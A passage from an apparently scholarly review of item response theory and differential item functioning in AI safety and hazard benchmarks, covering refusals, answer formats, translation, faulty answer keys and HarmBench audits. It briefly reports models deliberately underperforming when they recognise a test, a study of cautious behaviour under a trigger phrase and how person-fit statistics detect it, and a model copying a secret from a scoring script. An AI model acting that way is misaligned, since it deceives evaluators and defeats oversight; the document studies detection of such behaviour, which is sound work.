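when its refusals are unrelated to its chance of success. Suppose the assessor's two models can each solve 60% of the cyber tasks, but family B's model refuses 30% of them. It scores 42%. With all tasks at a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the assessor would estimate its ability at −0.32 instead of 0.41, although the two models are equally capable.

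Refusals lower a strong model's success rate more than a weak model's. A refusal rate of 30% lowers a weak model's success rate from 20% to 14%, a shift of 0.43 logits, and a strong model's from 90% to 63%, a shift of 1.67 logits. At that refusal rate, no model can score above 70%. Refusals therefore lower the top of the success curve, unlike exposure to test items, which raises the bottom.

Leaving refusals out of the score only partly corrects for them. Suppose family B's model refuses 30 of 100 tasks but could have solved 10 of those 30. If it solves 50 of the 70 tasks it attempts, it scores 71%, although it could have solved only 60% of the full set. To correct the score, an assessor would have to know which tasks the model refuses and how hard those tasks are for it.

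Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, compared abstention in 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families. One of their tests was BBQ, a benchmark on social stereotypes that always offers "unknown" as an option. That option is correct when the text leaves the question open, but wrong when the text answers it. On questions that the text did answer, two Gemini models abstained heavily and scored about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. The similar scores probably don't mean that the models understood the text equally badly.

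Comparing models from different developers cannot isolate the effect of tuning, because the models differ in other ways too. Jeong and colleagues therefore draw conclusions about tuning only from pairs of models with the same base. On questions without a clear answer, they measured the share of the base model's stereotypical or anti-stereotypical answers that became "unknown" after instruction tuning. The share was over 50% for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B and about 40% for Llama 3.1 8B, while earlier Llama models generally changed less. Tuning can therefore lead some model families to abstain more often than others.

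The tuned models may have kept the underlying associations. Preferences that abstention had hidden on BBQ reappeared on another test, which has no "unknown" option. The internal activations of base and tuned models were also very similar, scoring above 0.94 on a scale where 1 means that they match up to simple transformations. These findings fit a change in which questions the models answer, though similar activations don't prove equal capability. Tuned models were also generally more accurate than their base versions when the text gave the answer, so tuning did more than add refusals. These results come from questions about social bias, and extending them to hazardous tasks is conjecture.

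An assessor can analyse non-answers separately from wrong answers, as *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does. It gives models the same items in Chinese and English, records whether each response can be scored, and applies a McNemar test, which uses only the items that a model answered validly in one language but not the other. An assessor could compare a model before and after safety tuning in the same way. If the tuned version refuses 18 tasks that the earlier one answers, and the earlier one refuses 6 that the tuned one answers, the statistic is (18 − 6)²/(18 + 6) = 6, which exceeds the 5% cut-off of 3.84. The assessor could then check whether the earlier version solves the tasks that the tuned one refuses.

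### Answer formats, tools and awareness of testing

How an evaluator scores a model's responses can affect whether the model seems to favour certain answers. In their evaluation on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues used identical prompts to compare scoring by an option's label with scoring by its text.

They then measured how strongly items with the same correct option clustered on their map of models and items, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement). Scoring by label increased the clustering by 0.06 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.09) in the main analysis, which left out one small model. Displaying the labels without scoring by them did not increase it. The scoring method therefore changed which items favoured which models, with the models and prompts held fixed. Labels are also shorter than full answers and consist of different tokens, so the experiment doesn't show which difference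 was responsible.

A fixed preference for a letter doesn't explain the rest of the data well. When Luo and colleagues reassigned the letters but kept the options in place, models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time. An assessor who suspects this kind of bias should therefore change the order of the options as well as their labels.

Tools can also change which items are harder. A search tool makes obscure facts easy to find but may help little with a long chain of reasoning. If each developer tests its model with its own scaffold, the assessor cannot separate the scaffold's effect from the family's. Running every model with every scaffold separates them, but which family scores higher may depend on the scaffold. For example, each of two models might solve 60% of the tasks with its own developer's scaffold and 45% with the other's. Family A would then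 lead by 15 points if both were tested with developer A's scaffold, and family B would lead by 15 points if both were tested with developer B's.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it. This would make tasks look harder for that model than they are, perhaps only in settings that look artificial. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If the tasks would cause the same suspicion in real use, the test can still represent real use reasonably well. Clues in the environment are a greater problem, and an assessor can vary them while keeping the task the same.

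### The same question in another language

Translation can show how much wording changes an item's difficulty when the models and the underlying problem stay the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* covers 102 models on MGSM in 11 languages and 103 models on MMLU in 7. It finds significant DIF relative to English in 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items. These comparisons are between languages rather than model families.

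The share of flagged items ranges from 34% to 63% across languages on MGSM, where it is highest for Swahili and Telugu, and from 21% to 69% on MMLU, where it is highest for Swahili. For flagged items, the average shift in difficulty changes the chance of success by about 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. Item difficulties were generally more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects. All the models tested have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle translation better.

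These shifts could come from the translation, the tokenizer or the amount of training text in each language, and the analysis doesn't separate these causes. It does show that many items can become much harder or easier for the same group of models when the wording changes.

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, attributing language differences to the models rather than the questions. The study tested about 80 models in English and 13 other languages. It gave each question one difficulty for all languages, and each model a separate ability for each language and type of question. Suppose a group of equally able models solves a question 60% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Telugu, a gap of 0.81 logits. A DIF analysis could treat this gap as a change in the question's difficulty, while *The Masked Advantage* would treat it as lower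 ability in Telugu. If every question shifts by the same amount, both descriptions fit the responses equally well.

However, the many items with DIF on MGSM and MMLU are evidence against the strict assumption that translation leaves every item's difficulty unchanged. The averages that interest Zhang and colleagues could still be accurate if the shifts in difficulty cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues find that on questions that need no local knowledge, the models' estimated ability is on average 0.79 logits lower in the local language than in English. They then calculate the same difference for questions about local culture and subtract the first difference from the second. The result is positive in 98% of the model and language combinations they report, and its mean, calculated from their language averages, is about 0.75 logits. They conclude that models can reach local knowledge more easily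 through the local language, but weaker general proficiency in that language often hides this advantage.

Translation alone could produce some of this result. The questions without local content were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural questions from the local language into English. If translation in either direction makes a question t logits harder, it lowers the first difference by t, raises the second by t, and inflates the result by 2t. A t of just under 0.4 would account for the whole average. Native speakers screened the English translations, which should have limited the increase in difficulty, but an analysis that assumes translation leaves difficulty unchanged cannot estimate that increase.

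The comparison between developers' home regions is less vulnerable to this objection because all models saw the same translations. Models from China did 1.07 logits better on cultural questions asked in Chinese than in English, compared with 0.28 for other models. For Arabic, the figures were 0.82 for models from the United Arab Emirates and −0.12 for others. If an analyst estimated a single ability for each model, such differences could appear as family DIF. Regional training data are a plausible cause, but the tokenizers and post-training may also differ, and the regional averages include only six models from China and two from the Emirates.

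### Wrong answer keys

An item can also produce misleading results because its official answer is wrong. Paquin and Jain matched their MMLU data to a published re-check that had flagged 374 of 5,984 questions (6.25%) as faulty. The flagged questions had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others. They look hard because capable models give the right answer and are marked wrong.

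Equally able models from two families should reject a wrong answer key about equally often, so the error alone doesn't favour either family. But if models are matched only in broad ability bands, the item can seem biased against the more able family, whose models agree with the wrong key less often. A family may also have learned the wrong answer from the benchmark or from a dataset that copied its errors, which would give it an advantage on the item.

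Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, find such items from the responses of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They use a four-parameter model:

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here c is the chance of success at very low ability and d is the chance at very high ability. The method first estimates the models' abilities from items whose results agree with the overall ranking. It then fits each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If the fit with d = 0 is better, stronger models agree with the answer key less often, which suggests that the key is wrong.

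Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong keys. Among all items for which d = 0 fitted better, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 made the reference judgments by combining several strong models' opinions, so the figures could be too high if those models share mistakes.

Wrong answer keys can also reveal exposure to a test, because greater ability should not help a model reproduce an error. Land and Bikel checked six reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during post-training. One, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the detected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developer had trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets. Land and Bikel say they cannot tell from the responses whether the test leaked into these data or the developer optimised too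 closely for the benchmark.

On MMLU, wrong answer keys are too rare to explain most of the 30% to 45% of items in which Paquin and Jain found moderate or large DIF. DIF was also more common in science and mathematics than in other subjects, even though faulty questions were less common (4.7% against 7.0%).

### Matching a shift to its cause

Several causes can affect scores on the same task. A model family may have been trained on a published exploit and still refuse to reproduce it, so the two effects partly cancel in its score. The assessor should therefore change one condition at a time, starting with those that can be changed without access to the training process, such as the answer key, the tools and the scoring of refusals.

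| Cause | Pattern to expect | Test that would distinguish it | Link to DIF between families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to test items | Gains on published items, largest for weak models | New tasks with the same demands | Conjectured |
| Practice on the format | Gains on all items in that format | Equal practice for all models, or the same questions in another format | Shown for total scores, conjectured for single items |
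| Removal of hazardous text | Losses on the removed topics | The same questions with and without documents | Shown for models that differ only in training data, conjectured between families |
| Tokenizer | Shifts on numbers, ciphers, formulas and sequences | Different token boundaries with the model fixed | Conjectured |
| Refusals scored as failures | A ceiling on success, with the largest losses for strong models | Separate scoring of refusals, and a version of the model from before safety tuning | Shown for abstention on social-bias questions, conjectured for hazard scores |
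| Answer-format habits | Shifts that follow the correct option | Reordered options, and scoring by text instead of label | Shown for individual models, conjectured for whole families |
| Tools and scaffolds | Gains on the steps that the tools take over | Every model with every scaffold | Conjectured |
| Deliberate underperformance | Failures where the setting looks like a test | The same task with fewer signs of testing | Conjectured |
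| Regional training data | Gains on local questions in the local language | Home-region and other models on the same translations | Shown for groups by region, with training data conjectured as the cause |
| Wrong answer key | Success that falls as ability rises, in every family | A check of the key | Conjectured |

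## What has been found on safety and dangerous capability tests?

A test of dangerous behaviour can measure what a model is willing to do or what it is able to do. θ is the tendency to decline harmful requests on a refusal benchmark, and the skill or knowledge that an attacker could use on a capability benchmark. Refusals make this skill or knowledge harder to measure.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 12 commercial models' knowledge of chemical and biological hazards and their resistance to five rounds of escalating requests. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 differed by only 0.01 logits in knowledge, but Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for resistance and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. Much of this gap may come from the service around the model. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing in 68% of the turns, probably because a filter removed the replies, and Jin and colleagues scored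 these turns as refusals. On the scenarios where it gave at least one visible reply, Claude Opus 4 scored 72.8.

Most published item-level work on safety tests concerns willingness, so it provides only indirect evidence about dangerous capability.

### Does HarmBench measure one tendency to refuse?

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examines HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford. Four of its five datasets concern harmful requests, but three of these have average pass rates of 92% to 94%, which leaves little variation to analyse. The audit therefore uses the fourth, HarmBench, where the average is 67%. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, graded every response, and the audit counts a pass only if both gave full marks. The resulting pass/fail table covers 81 models and 398 items. Of these items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place the request in a longer scenario,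 and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

To test whether one ability is enough to explain the responses, the audit holds out a fifth of them, fits several IRT models to the rest, and checks how well each model predicts the held-out responses. It scores the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the IRT model gave the actual outcome. The last column converts log-loss back into a typical q.

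| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical q |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten abilities, free to affect any item | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three abilities, one per kind of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one per harm domain | 0.255 | 77% |

The result in the first row is suspicious. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should not predict this much worse unless the estimation went wrong or overfitted the 81 AI models. The other one-ability models are a fairer comparison, and the three-ability model beat the better of them in all five random splits of the data.

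The copyright items account for much of the improvement. The abilities for direct requests and scenarios correlate at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. According to the audit, this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright items, separating direct requests from scenarios reduced log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278. The gain is consistent but small, raising the typical q by about one percentage point.

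### OpenAI and Anthropic models on the same items

The audit also tests for DIF between OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11, the only developers to meet its minimum of eight models. It applies the Mantel–Haenszel test within three ability bands, using the simulated cut-offs described earlier. With models matched on a single refusal ability, 13 of the 398 items (3.3%) exceed the strict cut-off, which limits the risk of even one false alarm. Logistic regression flags 17. The audit does not list the flagged items and its statistics are absolute values, so readers cannot tell which developer the items favour.

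It then repeats the test with models matched separately on each kind of request. The table compares the strict cut-off with looser ones, which each item would exceed by chance 5% of the time.

| Models matched on | Items | Over the strict cut-off | Over the item's own cut-off | Expected by chance in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 398 | 13 | 94 | 20 |
| Direct requests | 199 | 0 | 27 | 10 |
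| Scenarios | 99 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| Copyright | 100 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

Separate matching reduces the strict flags from 13 to 1, as we would expect if the developers' models have different strengths across the three kinds of request. But the looser flags fall only from 94 to 50, which is still two and a half times the number expected by chance, so less DIF has disappeared than the drop in strict flags suggests.

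Separate matching can also hide DIF, because a shift shared by all the scenario items would count as a difference in ability on scenarios. The audit therefore does not claim that there are no real differences between the developers. When it matches models within the seven harm domains instead, most of the remaining strict flags are in cybercrime, where the Mantel–Haenszel test flags 2 of 67 items and logistic regression flags 4.

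The same audit clearly shows impact without detectable DIF. Closed models passed 78% of HarmBench items on average and open-weight models passed 51%, but no item exceeded the strict DIF cut-off between the two groups.

The absence of strict flags is weak evidence, especially between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models pass 87% and 89% of the items, leaving few failures to compare. At pass rates near 87%, a gap would have to be about 2.2 logits to reach significance in a single test on 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, even if the models were independent and before correcting for testing 398 items. But the models are not independent, since Anthropic's 11 include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended thinking. Treating such pairs as separate models can produce false flags.

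The graders are another possible source of DIF. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini rated answers from GPT models 7.9 points more harmful than other graders did on average, and answers from other model families 1.4 to 2.6 points more harmful. GPT-4o, a closely related model, is one of HELM Safety's two graders. If it has a similar bias, an item could show DIF even when equally willing models from both developers give equally harmful answers.

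### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyse eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 usable items. They fit a two-parameter model to each benchmark, then run a factor analysis on the estimated abilities of the 134 models with complete data. One factor explains 47% of the variation in these abilities, two explain 69%, and three explain 77%.

The three factors are labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, both sets of harmful requests, measure refusal strictness, and the abilities they measure correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, measures the same factor in reverse. Do-Not-Answer also consists of requests that models should refuse, but it falls under truthfulness with TruthfulQA, so a benchmark's stated purpose is an unreliable guide to what its score reflects.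 The third factor is less certain because one of the criteria in a separate analysis of individual items favoured two factors.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues model HarmBench as measuring a single ability, which seems to conflict with the audit. However, their version has 296 items, which suggests that they left out the 100 copyright items that account for most of the extra structure the audit found.

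They do not test for DIF by developer. Their largest groups are 36 models from Alibaba and 19 from Mistral. Even if these models were all independent, a gap between the two groups on a single item would have to be at least about 1.1 logits to be significant.

Their checks on discrimination suggest that any test for non-uniform DIF would need particular care. They split the models randomly into two halves, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. An AdvBench item with an estimated discrimination of 4 would typically fall to about 1.1. This drop comes from chance differences between two halves of one pool, but an analyst comparing two developers' models could easily mistake a similar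 drop for non-uniform DIF.

The instability arises because, when an item happens to separate the models perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, so there is no finite best estimate of the item's discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore add prior distributions that make extreme values less likely, which raises the retained share to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

When most models score near the maximum on a benchmark, a few items can also produce large differences in estimated ability. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fits two-parameter item response models to six safety benchmarks to shorten them. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models score above 95%, but their estimated abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. Models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% can be almost five units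 apart because of about 42 items. If one developer had trained its models on dialogues similar to those 42, their lead would look like a very large difference in safety.

### Finding one unusual model

Tests for DIF need several models per family, whereas person-fit statistics check one model at a time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a statistic called l_z, which measures how plausible a model's pattern of passes and failures is given its estimated ability:

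$$\ell = \sum_j \left[x_j \ln P_j + (1-x_j)\ln(1-P_j)\right], \qquad l_z = \frac{\ell - E(\ell)}{SD(\ell)}$$

Here x_j is 1 if the model passes item j and 0 if it fails, and P_j is its predicted chance of passing. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. It then has a probability of 0.81 of passing only the easy item and 0.01 of passing only the hard one. Both results give the same total score, but the second gives a much lower l_z.

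In an experiment on 196 HarmBench items, researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction on every item, some only in their weakest harm category, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. At a cut-off that flags 10% of ordinary models, the person-fit statistic l_z detected 90% of the runs with the instruction in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those with the instruction on every item.

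A uniform change, like a uniform shift in difficulty, is hard to detect because it looks like the ordinary behaviour of a model with a different ability. In the experiment, uniform changes raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits. Comparing each model with its own earlier ability estimate detected 84% of the runs with a uniform change, and combining both checks detected 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. The models were prompted to be cautious on a refusal test, so detection rates could be lower for a model trained to hide a dangerous skill.

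An assessor could also use person-fit statistics to look for DIF. If many items worked differently for one developer's models, those models would tend to have low values of l_z, even if no single item showed significant DIF. The item parameters would have to be estimated mainly from other developers' models, though, because a family that dominates the calibration will seem to fit well.

Results can also change over time for reasons unrelated to the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one model service's scored answers had changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items after two months, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation. The model's name was the same, but an assessor who used that model to link two test sessions would probably have been comparing two different systems.

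### What pooled calibration assumes about hazard knowledge

Item-level data on hazardous knowledge come from fewer models. For the biology questions of WMDP, whose scores mostly follow general reasoning, Spagliardi and colleagues calibrate 1,273 items on 29 models. Jin and colleagues calibrate 3,773 four-choice questions on just 12, namely four Claude models, four GPT models, three DeepSeek models and one Kimi model. They fix every discrimination at 1, a sensible choice with so few models, and calculate each question's difficulty from p, the share of the 12 models that answer it correctly:

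$$b = \ln\frac{1-p}{p-0.25}$$

The 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. The formula is exact if all models have an ability of zero. Since p comes from 12 answers and Jin and colleagues adjust the values at the extremes, b can take only ten values.

Pooling assumes that a question is equally hard for equally able models from all four families. Suppose all 12 models have an ability of zero, but a question has a difficulty of 1 for the Claude models and 0 for the others. The expected success rates are 45% and 62.5%, which pool to 57% and give a difficulty of 0.31. This estimate is 0.69 logits too low for the Claude models and 0.31 too high for the others. If the question were harder only for the one Kimi model, the pooled difficulty would be 0.08, and almost all of the extra difficulty would be attributed to Kimi knowing less.

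These errors have little effect on the order of the 12 models, because ranking by estimated ability gives nearly the same result as ranking by plain accuracy (rank correlations of 0.99 in biology and 1.00 in chemistry). The order also stays nearly the same when Jin and colleagues leave each model out of the calibration in turn. But neither result is evidence of invariance. If leaked answers raised one family's accuracy, the ability and accuracy rankings would both include the gain. Leaving out one Claude model still leaves the other three in the calibration. The calibration also has no term for family, so it cannot detect DIF between families.

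Some of the questions come from Chinese college-entrance exams and were given to the models in Chinese. An analyst looking for DIF could start by checking whether the DeepSeek and Kimi models do better on these questions than equally able models from the other two families.

Refusing to answer can also lower a model's knowledge score, because empty replies count as wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 78.4% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 84.7% for the older Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.8 scored 7 points higher in chemistry. The newer model may have weaker biology knowledge, or a filter may have blocked some of its answers. Counting its empty replies to the biology questions would help distinguish these explanations.

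Most of the questions test ordinary science, and only 304 (8%) concern specific hazards. The models' ranking on those 304 has a correlation of 0.93 with their ranking on the full set. Kimi K3 drops from second to fourth, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro overtakes GPT-5.5 by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Because 265 of the 304 are chemistry questions, this check provides little information about hazardous biology.

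### Defensive cyber tasks

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find and repair security flaws in real software. The agents are not told what the flaws are or where they are. A repair passes only if it blocks the attack and the software still works. Eleven agents each attempted all 250 tasks four times. The tasks are defensive, but many attacks also involve finding an unknown flaw.

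The study fits a Rasch model to the results but does not check invariance. Its design would make this difficult, because each of the 11 agents uses a model from a different developer. If a task is unusually hard for GPT-6 Astra, these data cannot show whether it would also be hard for other OpenAI models. Three agents also run on their own developer's software, while the other eight share a common tool, so the effects of model and software cannot be fully separated.

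Under the Rasch model, the most able agent should have the highest expected score on every type of task. In the results, the leading agent varies by programming language and across the ten classes of security weakness. Luck could explain some of this variation, since the four best agents score between 64.2% and 67.1% and each class has only 17 to 40 tasks.

Comparing which tasks two of those agents solved is more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and the reverse was true of 17 tasks. If the Rasch model held and the agents were equally able, only luck could produce these differences, and luck matters mainly on tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Claude Opus 5.5 had such mixed results on 66 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 44. Assuming that difficulties are evenly spread, there should then be about 23 tasks that only one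 agent solved, but there were 50. This suggests that some tasks differ in difficulty between the two agents, although an uneven spread of difficulties could explain part of the excess.

Some of the difference may also come from refusals. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt as a failure when the model's provider declines the request, for example because of a safety filter. If a filter blocked all four of an agent's attempts at a task, the task would look impossible for that agent.

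The benchmark has 100 public tasks, released with reference solutions, and 150 private tasks, so an assessor could later check for exposure by comparing results on the two sets.

### Why restricted suites are hard to check

None of these results shows whether the items in a laboratory's or government institute's restricted biology, chemistry or cyber suite work alike across developers. Testing for DIF need not reveal any hazardous content, because it requires only a table of passes and failures, with a code for each item and the family of each model. But experts have to read each flagged item to judge whether it is faulty or measures a second capability, and outsiders often cannot do so. Jin and colleagues, for example, keep their questions and the models' raw answers under controlled access.

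The number of models is a harder limit, since a dozen models are too few to flag any of 100 tasks after a strict correction for multiple testing. A laboratory that runs a suite only on its own models has no responses from other families to compare.

Researchers cannot test for differential item functioning when developers publish only total scores. Two models that each solve 60 of 100 tasks may have solved the same 60 or have only 20 in common, and their published scores would be identical either way.

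## Does comparing hazards require invariance, and what helps where it fails?

Few hazard suites allow a test for DIF, but a simple argument suggests that an assessor doesn't need invariance. If a task is itself a harmful step, such as completing an attack on a simulated company network, a model that succeeds has shown that it can take that step. The harm to a victim would be the same whether the model understood the network, persisted through hundreds of commands or remembered a published write-up.

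### When success is enough

The argument assumes that the simulation resembles a real attack. A test on a network without defenders shows only that a model can attack undefended networks. Leaving out defenders may also distort the comparison between families, because defenders would stop one family's models more often if those models set off more alarms.

The success must also be genuine. A model that copies the secret string out of the scoring script hasn't attacked the network, so somebody has to read the transcripts. A model that remembers the solution could still use it on any real network with the same flaw, but its success is weak evidence about other networks.

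The assessor's question must also be about this attack, not cyber skill in general. *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity*, a paper on educational testing, notes that testers sometimes care about a performance in its own right but more often use it to infer knowledge or skill. The paper applies the same standards of validity to all kinds of assessment, so they still apply to a realistic task when an assessor treats success on it as evidence of skill.

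When these conditions hold, the assessor can compare two models without estimating θ. If family A's model completes the attack in 45 of 50 attempts and family B's does in 20 of 50, A's model is the more reliable attacker of this network under these conditions, even if the task has large DIF.

The same reasoning applies to a set of tasks drawn at random from a defined collection of attacks. Each model's success rate on the sample estimates its success rate on the whole collection, and if some tasks are harder for one family than for another, this adds sampling error but no bias. However, nobody has a list of all possible attacks, so assessors use existing tasks, which may overrepresent attacks that one developer trained on.

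### Failures, other tasks and other task sets

The argument is much weaker for failures. A model may fail because it refused, worked poorly with the scaffold or recognised the test. An assessor who concludes from two failures that both models lack the skill has to assume that the test drew out each family's abilities equally well, which is close to assuming invariance.

A model can also fail a few times and still be a serious hazard. If attempts are independent, a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of failing ten times in a row, but an attacker who runs it a hundred times has an 87% chance of at least one success.

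Extending a result to other tasks is risky too. *Educational Assessment*, an analysis of proposals for performance-based school examinations, cites evidence that performance depends heavily on the particular task. If the same is true of AI models, a model's success at breaking into one network is limited evidence that it can break into another. If a model completes six of ten attacks drawn at random from a collection, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the whole collection is 26% to 88%.

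*The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* treats "authenticity" and "directness" as claims about validity that need evidence. Calling a test authentic implies that it leaves out nothing important, and calling it direct implies that it adds nothing irrelevant. A simulated attack could fall short of authenticity by giving the model its target, since choosing a target is part of the real crime. It could fall short of directness by requiring a report in an unusual format.

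The argument fails for comparisons between different task sets, because success rates on two sets of attacks don't show which model's hazard is greater. An assessor could instead compare the harm that each completed attack would cause. That avoids estimating a common ability, but it requires judging, for example, whether shutting down a hospital's computers is worse than stealing a company's source code.

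### Do comparisons between people require invariance?

Psychometricians disagree about whether comparisons require invariance. *Does strict invariance matter?* calls invariance a prerequisite for valid comparisons between groups, and finds that scalar invariance isn't enough to compare average ability on pass-or-fail items. The factor model for such items assumes an unobserved continuous response behind each pass or fail, and an item's discrimination a equals its loading divided by the standard deviation of the residual. If that standard deviation is twice as large in family B as in family A, a is half as large in family B, even when the loadings are equal. In IRT, valid comparisons still require each item's discrimination a and difficulty b to be equal across families.

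*To Check or Not to Check?* argues that invariance isn't sufficient for validity, because invariance tests don't detect an influence that affects all items equally. It also argues that invariance isn't necessary, because differences in how items function across groups are inherent in measurement rather than a defect.

In *Different Kinds of DIF*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002) discuss questions that lead people to compare themselves with their own group. For instance, a man and a woman of the same height may answer "I am tall" differently. Such items meet the definition of bias, but Borsboom and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the statistical model and the way people arrive at their answers. The items themselves need not be invalid.

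Some practical evidence also suggests that plain averages can work well. Bratt's *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* analysed social and political trust among 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Countries' average scores were practically indistinguishable from their scores on factors estimated under approximate invariance. But two methods can agree because the same bias affects both, so the result supports using simple averages for description more than it rules out bias.

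Much of the disagreement depends on what a score is for. An assessor who defines cyber hazard as success on one fixed suite can compare models on that suite even if its tasks have DIF. But without further evidence, the assessor can't replace the suite or claim that the same difference between models would appear on another one.

### Is a ranking a measurement?

Sühr and colleagues take the stricter view for AI models. In a position paper first released in July 2025, they write that invariance "cannot be taken for granted" even between language models, because developers tune them to different degrees on different data. They accept that a leaderboard can produce a useful ranking, but argue that researchers would have to show that the test has stronger properties to call its scores measurements.

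They also present a reply by Hardt, who argues that benchmarks have driven progress by producing stable rankings. When researchers recreated the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracies changed but their ranking stayed the same. Later studies found similar stability under other conditions. An assessor who only wants to know which model is more capable might therefore not need invariance.

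Sühr and colleagues answer that the changes in accuracy make the specific scores almost meaningless, and that rankings are stable only when the models share the same training data. Other studies have even found no relationship, or an inverse one, between performance on an original test and on a new version. Both of Sühr and colleagues' points matter for hazard assessment, because safety thresholds usually depend on a level of performance, not a rank, and rival developers use different training data.

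Their answer goes somewhat too far. A large change in accuracy between two tests shows that the score depends on the test, but a model that completed a harmful task 45 times out of 50 still completed it. Zheng and Yang also found that rankings were largely stable among models with very different training data. But they compared subsets of the same benchmarks, so their result is weaker evidence of stability than a ranking that holds on a new test.

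### Stating a theory of capability first

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only given a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators usually leave this theory unstated. Accuracy treats every item as equally informative, whereas under IRT two AI models with the same accuracy can have different abilities. Cognitive diagnostic models describe a set of separate skills. In one version, an AI model needs all the skills associated with an item to answer it correctly, and in another, any one of them is enough.

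To show that the choice matters, they tested seven open models on eight language and reasoning tasks, using several wordings of each question. Accuracy and IRT ranked the models in roughly the same order. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, while its IRT ability estimate was lower on the task with easier questions.

Two theories of separate skills gave more clearly different results. Under the first, only poor social reasoning could explain failures on a film-recommendation task. The second added world knowledge as a skill, which could also explain them, and it gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

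A hazard assessor faces a similar choice when a model solves short exploits but not long ones. The model may have moderate cyber skill, or good cyber skill but poor long-run tool use. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve, and which sources of variation they model or hold fixed. Evaluators should also repeat the analysis under other plausible theories where they can.

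Jo and Wilson discuss two objections. The first is that benchmarks are engineering tools, useful because they are simple and quick to run, so some ambiguity about what they measure is acceptable. They reply that even a rough benchmark involves assumptions about which variation matters, and that stating those assumptions needn't slow anyone down. The second is that evaluations should predict real outcomes, such as safety incidents, whatever skills underlie them. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction matters but consider it complementary to knowing what a score means.

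The second objection is close to the argument from harmful tasks. It would be more persuasive if assessors had many outcomes to check their predictions against, but there are few for the rare, severe attacks that hazard thresholds address. Assessors therefore have to extrapolate from tests, and a stated theory at least lets others examine the extrapolation.

### How much DIF changes a total score

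Before choosing a remedy, an assessor should check how much the DIF matters for the score in question. Differential test functioning at ability θ is the average gap in success rates over all J items:

$$D(\theta)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[P_{jB}(\theta)-P_{jA}(\theta)\right]$$

Suppose a suite has 20 tasks with a discrimination of 1, and a model from family A has a 50% chance of success on each. Four of the tasks are one logit easier for family B. An equally able model from family B then has a 73.1% chance on those four, so its expected score is 4 × 23.1/20, or 4.6, percentage points higher than the family A model's. An assessor who ignored the DIF would overestimate the family B model's ability by about 0.19 logits.

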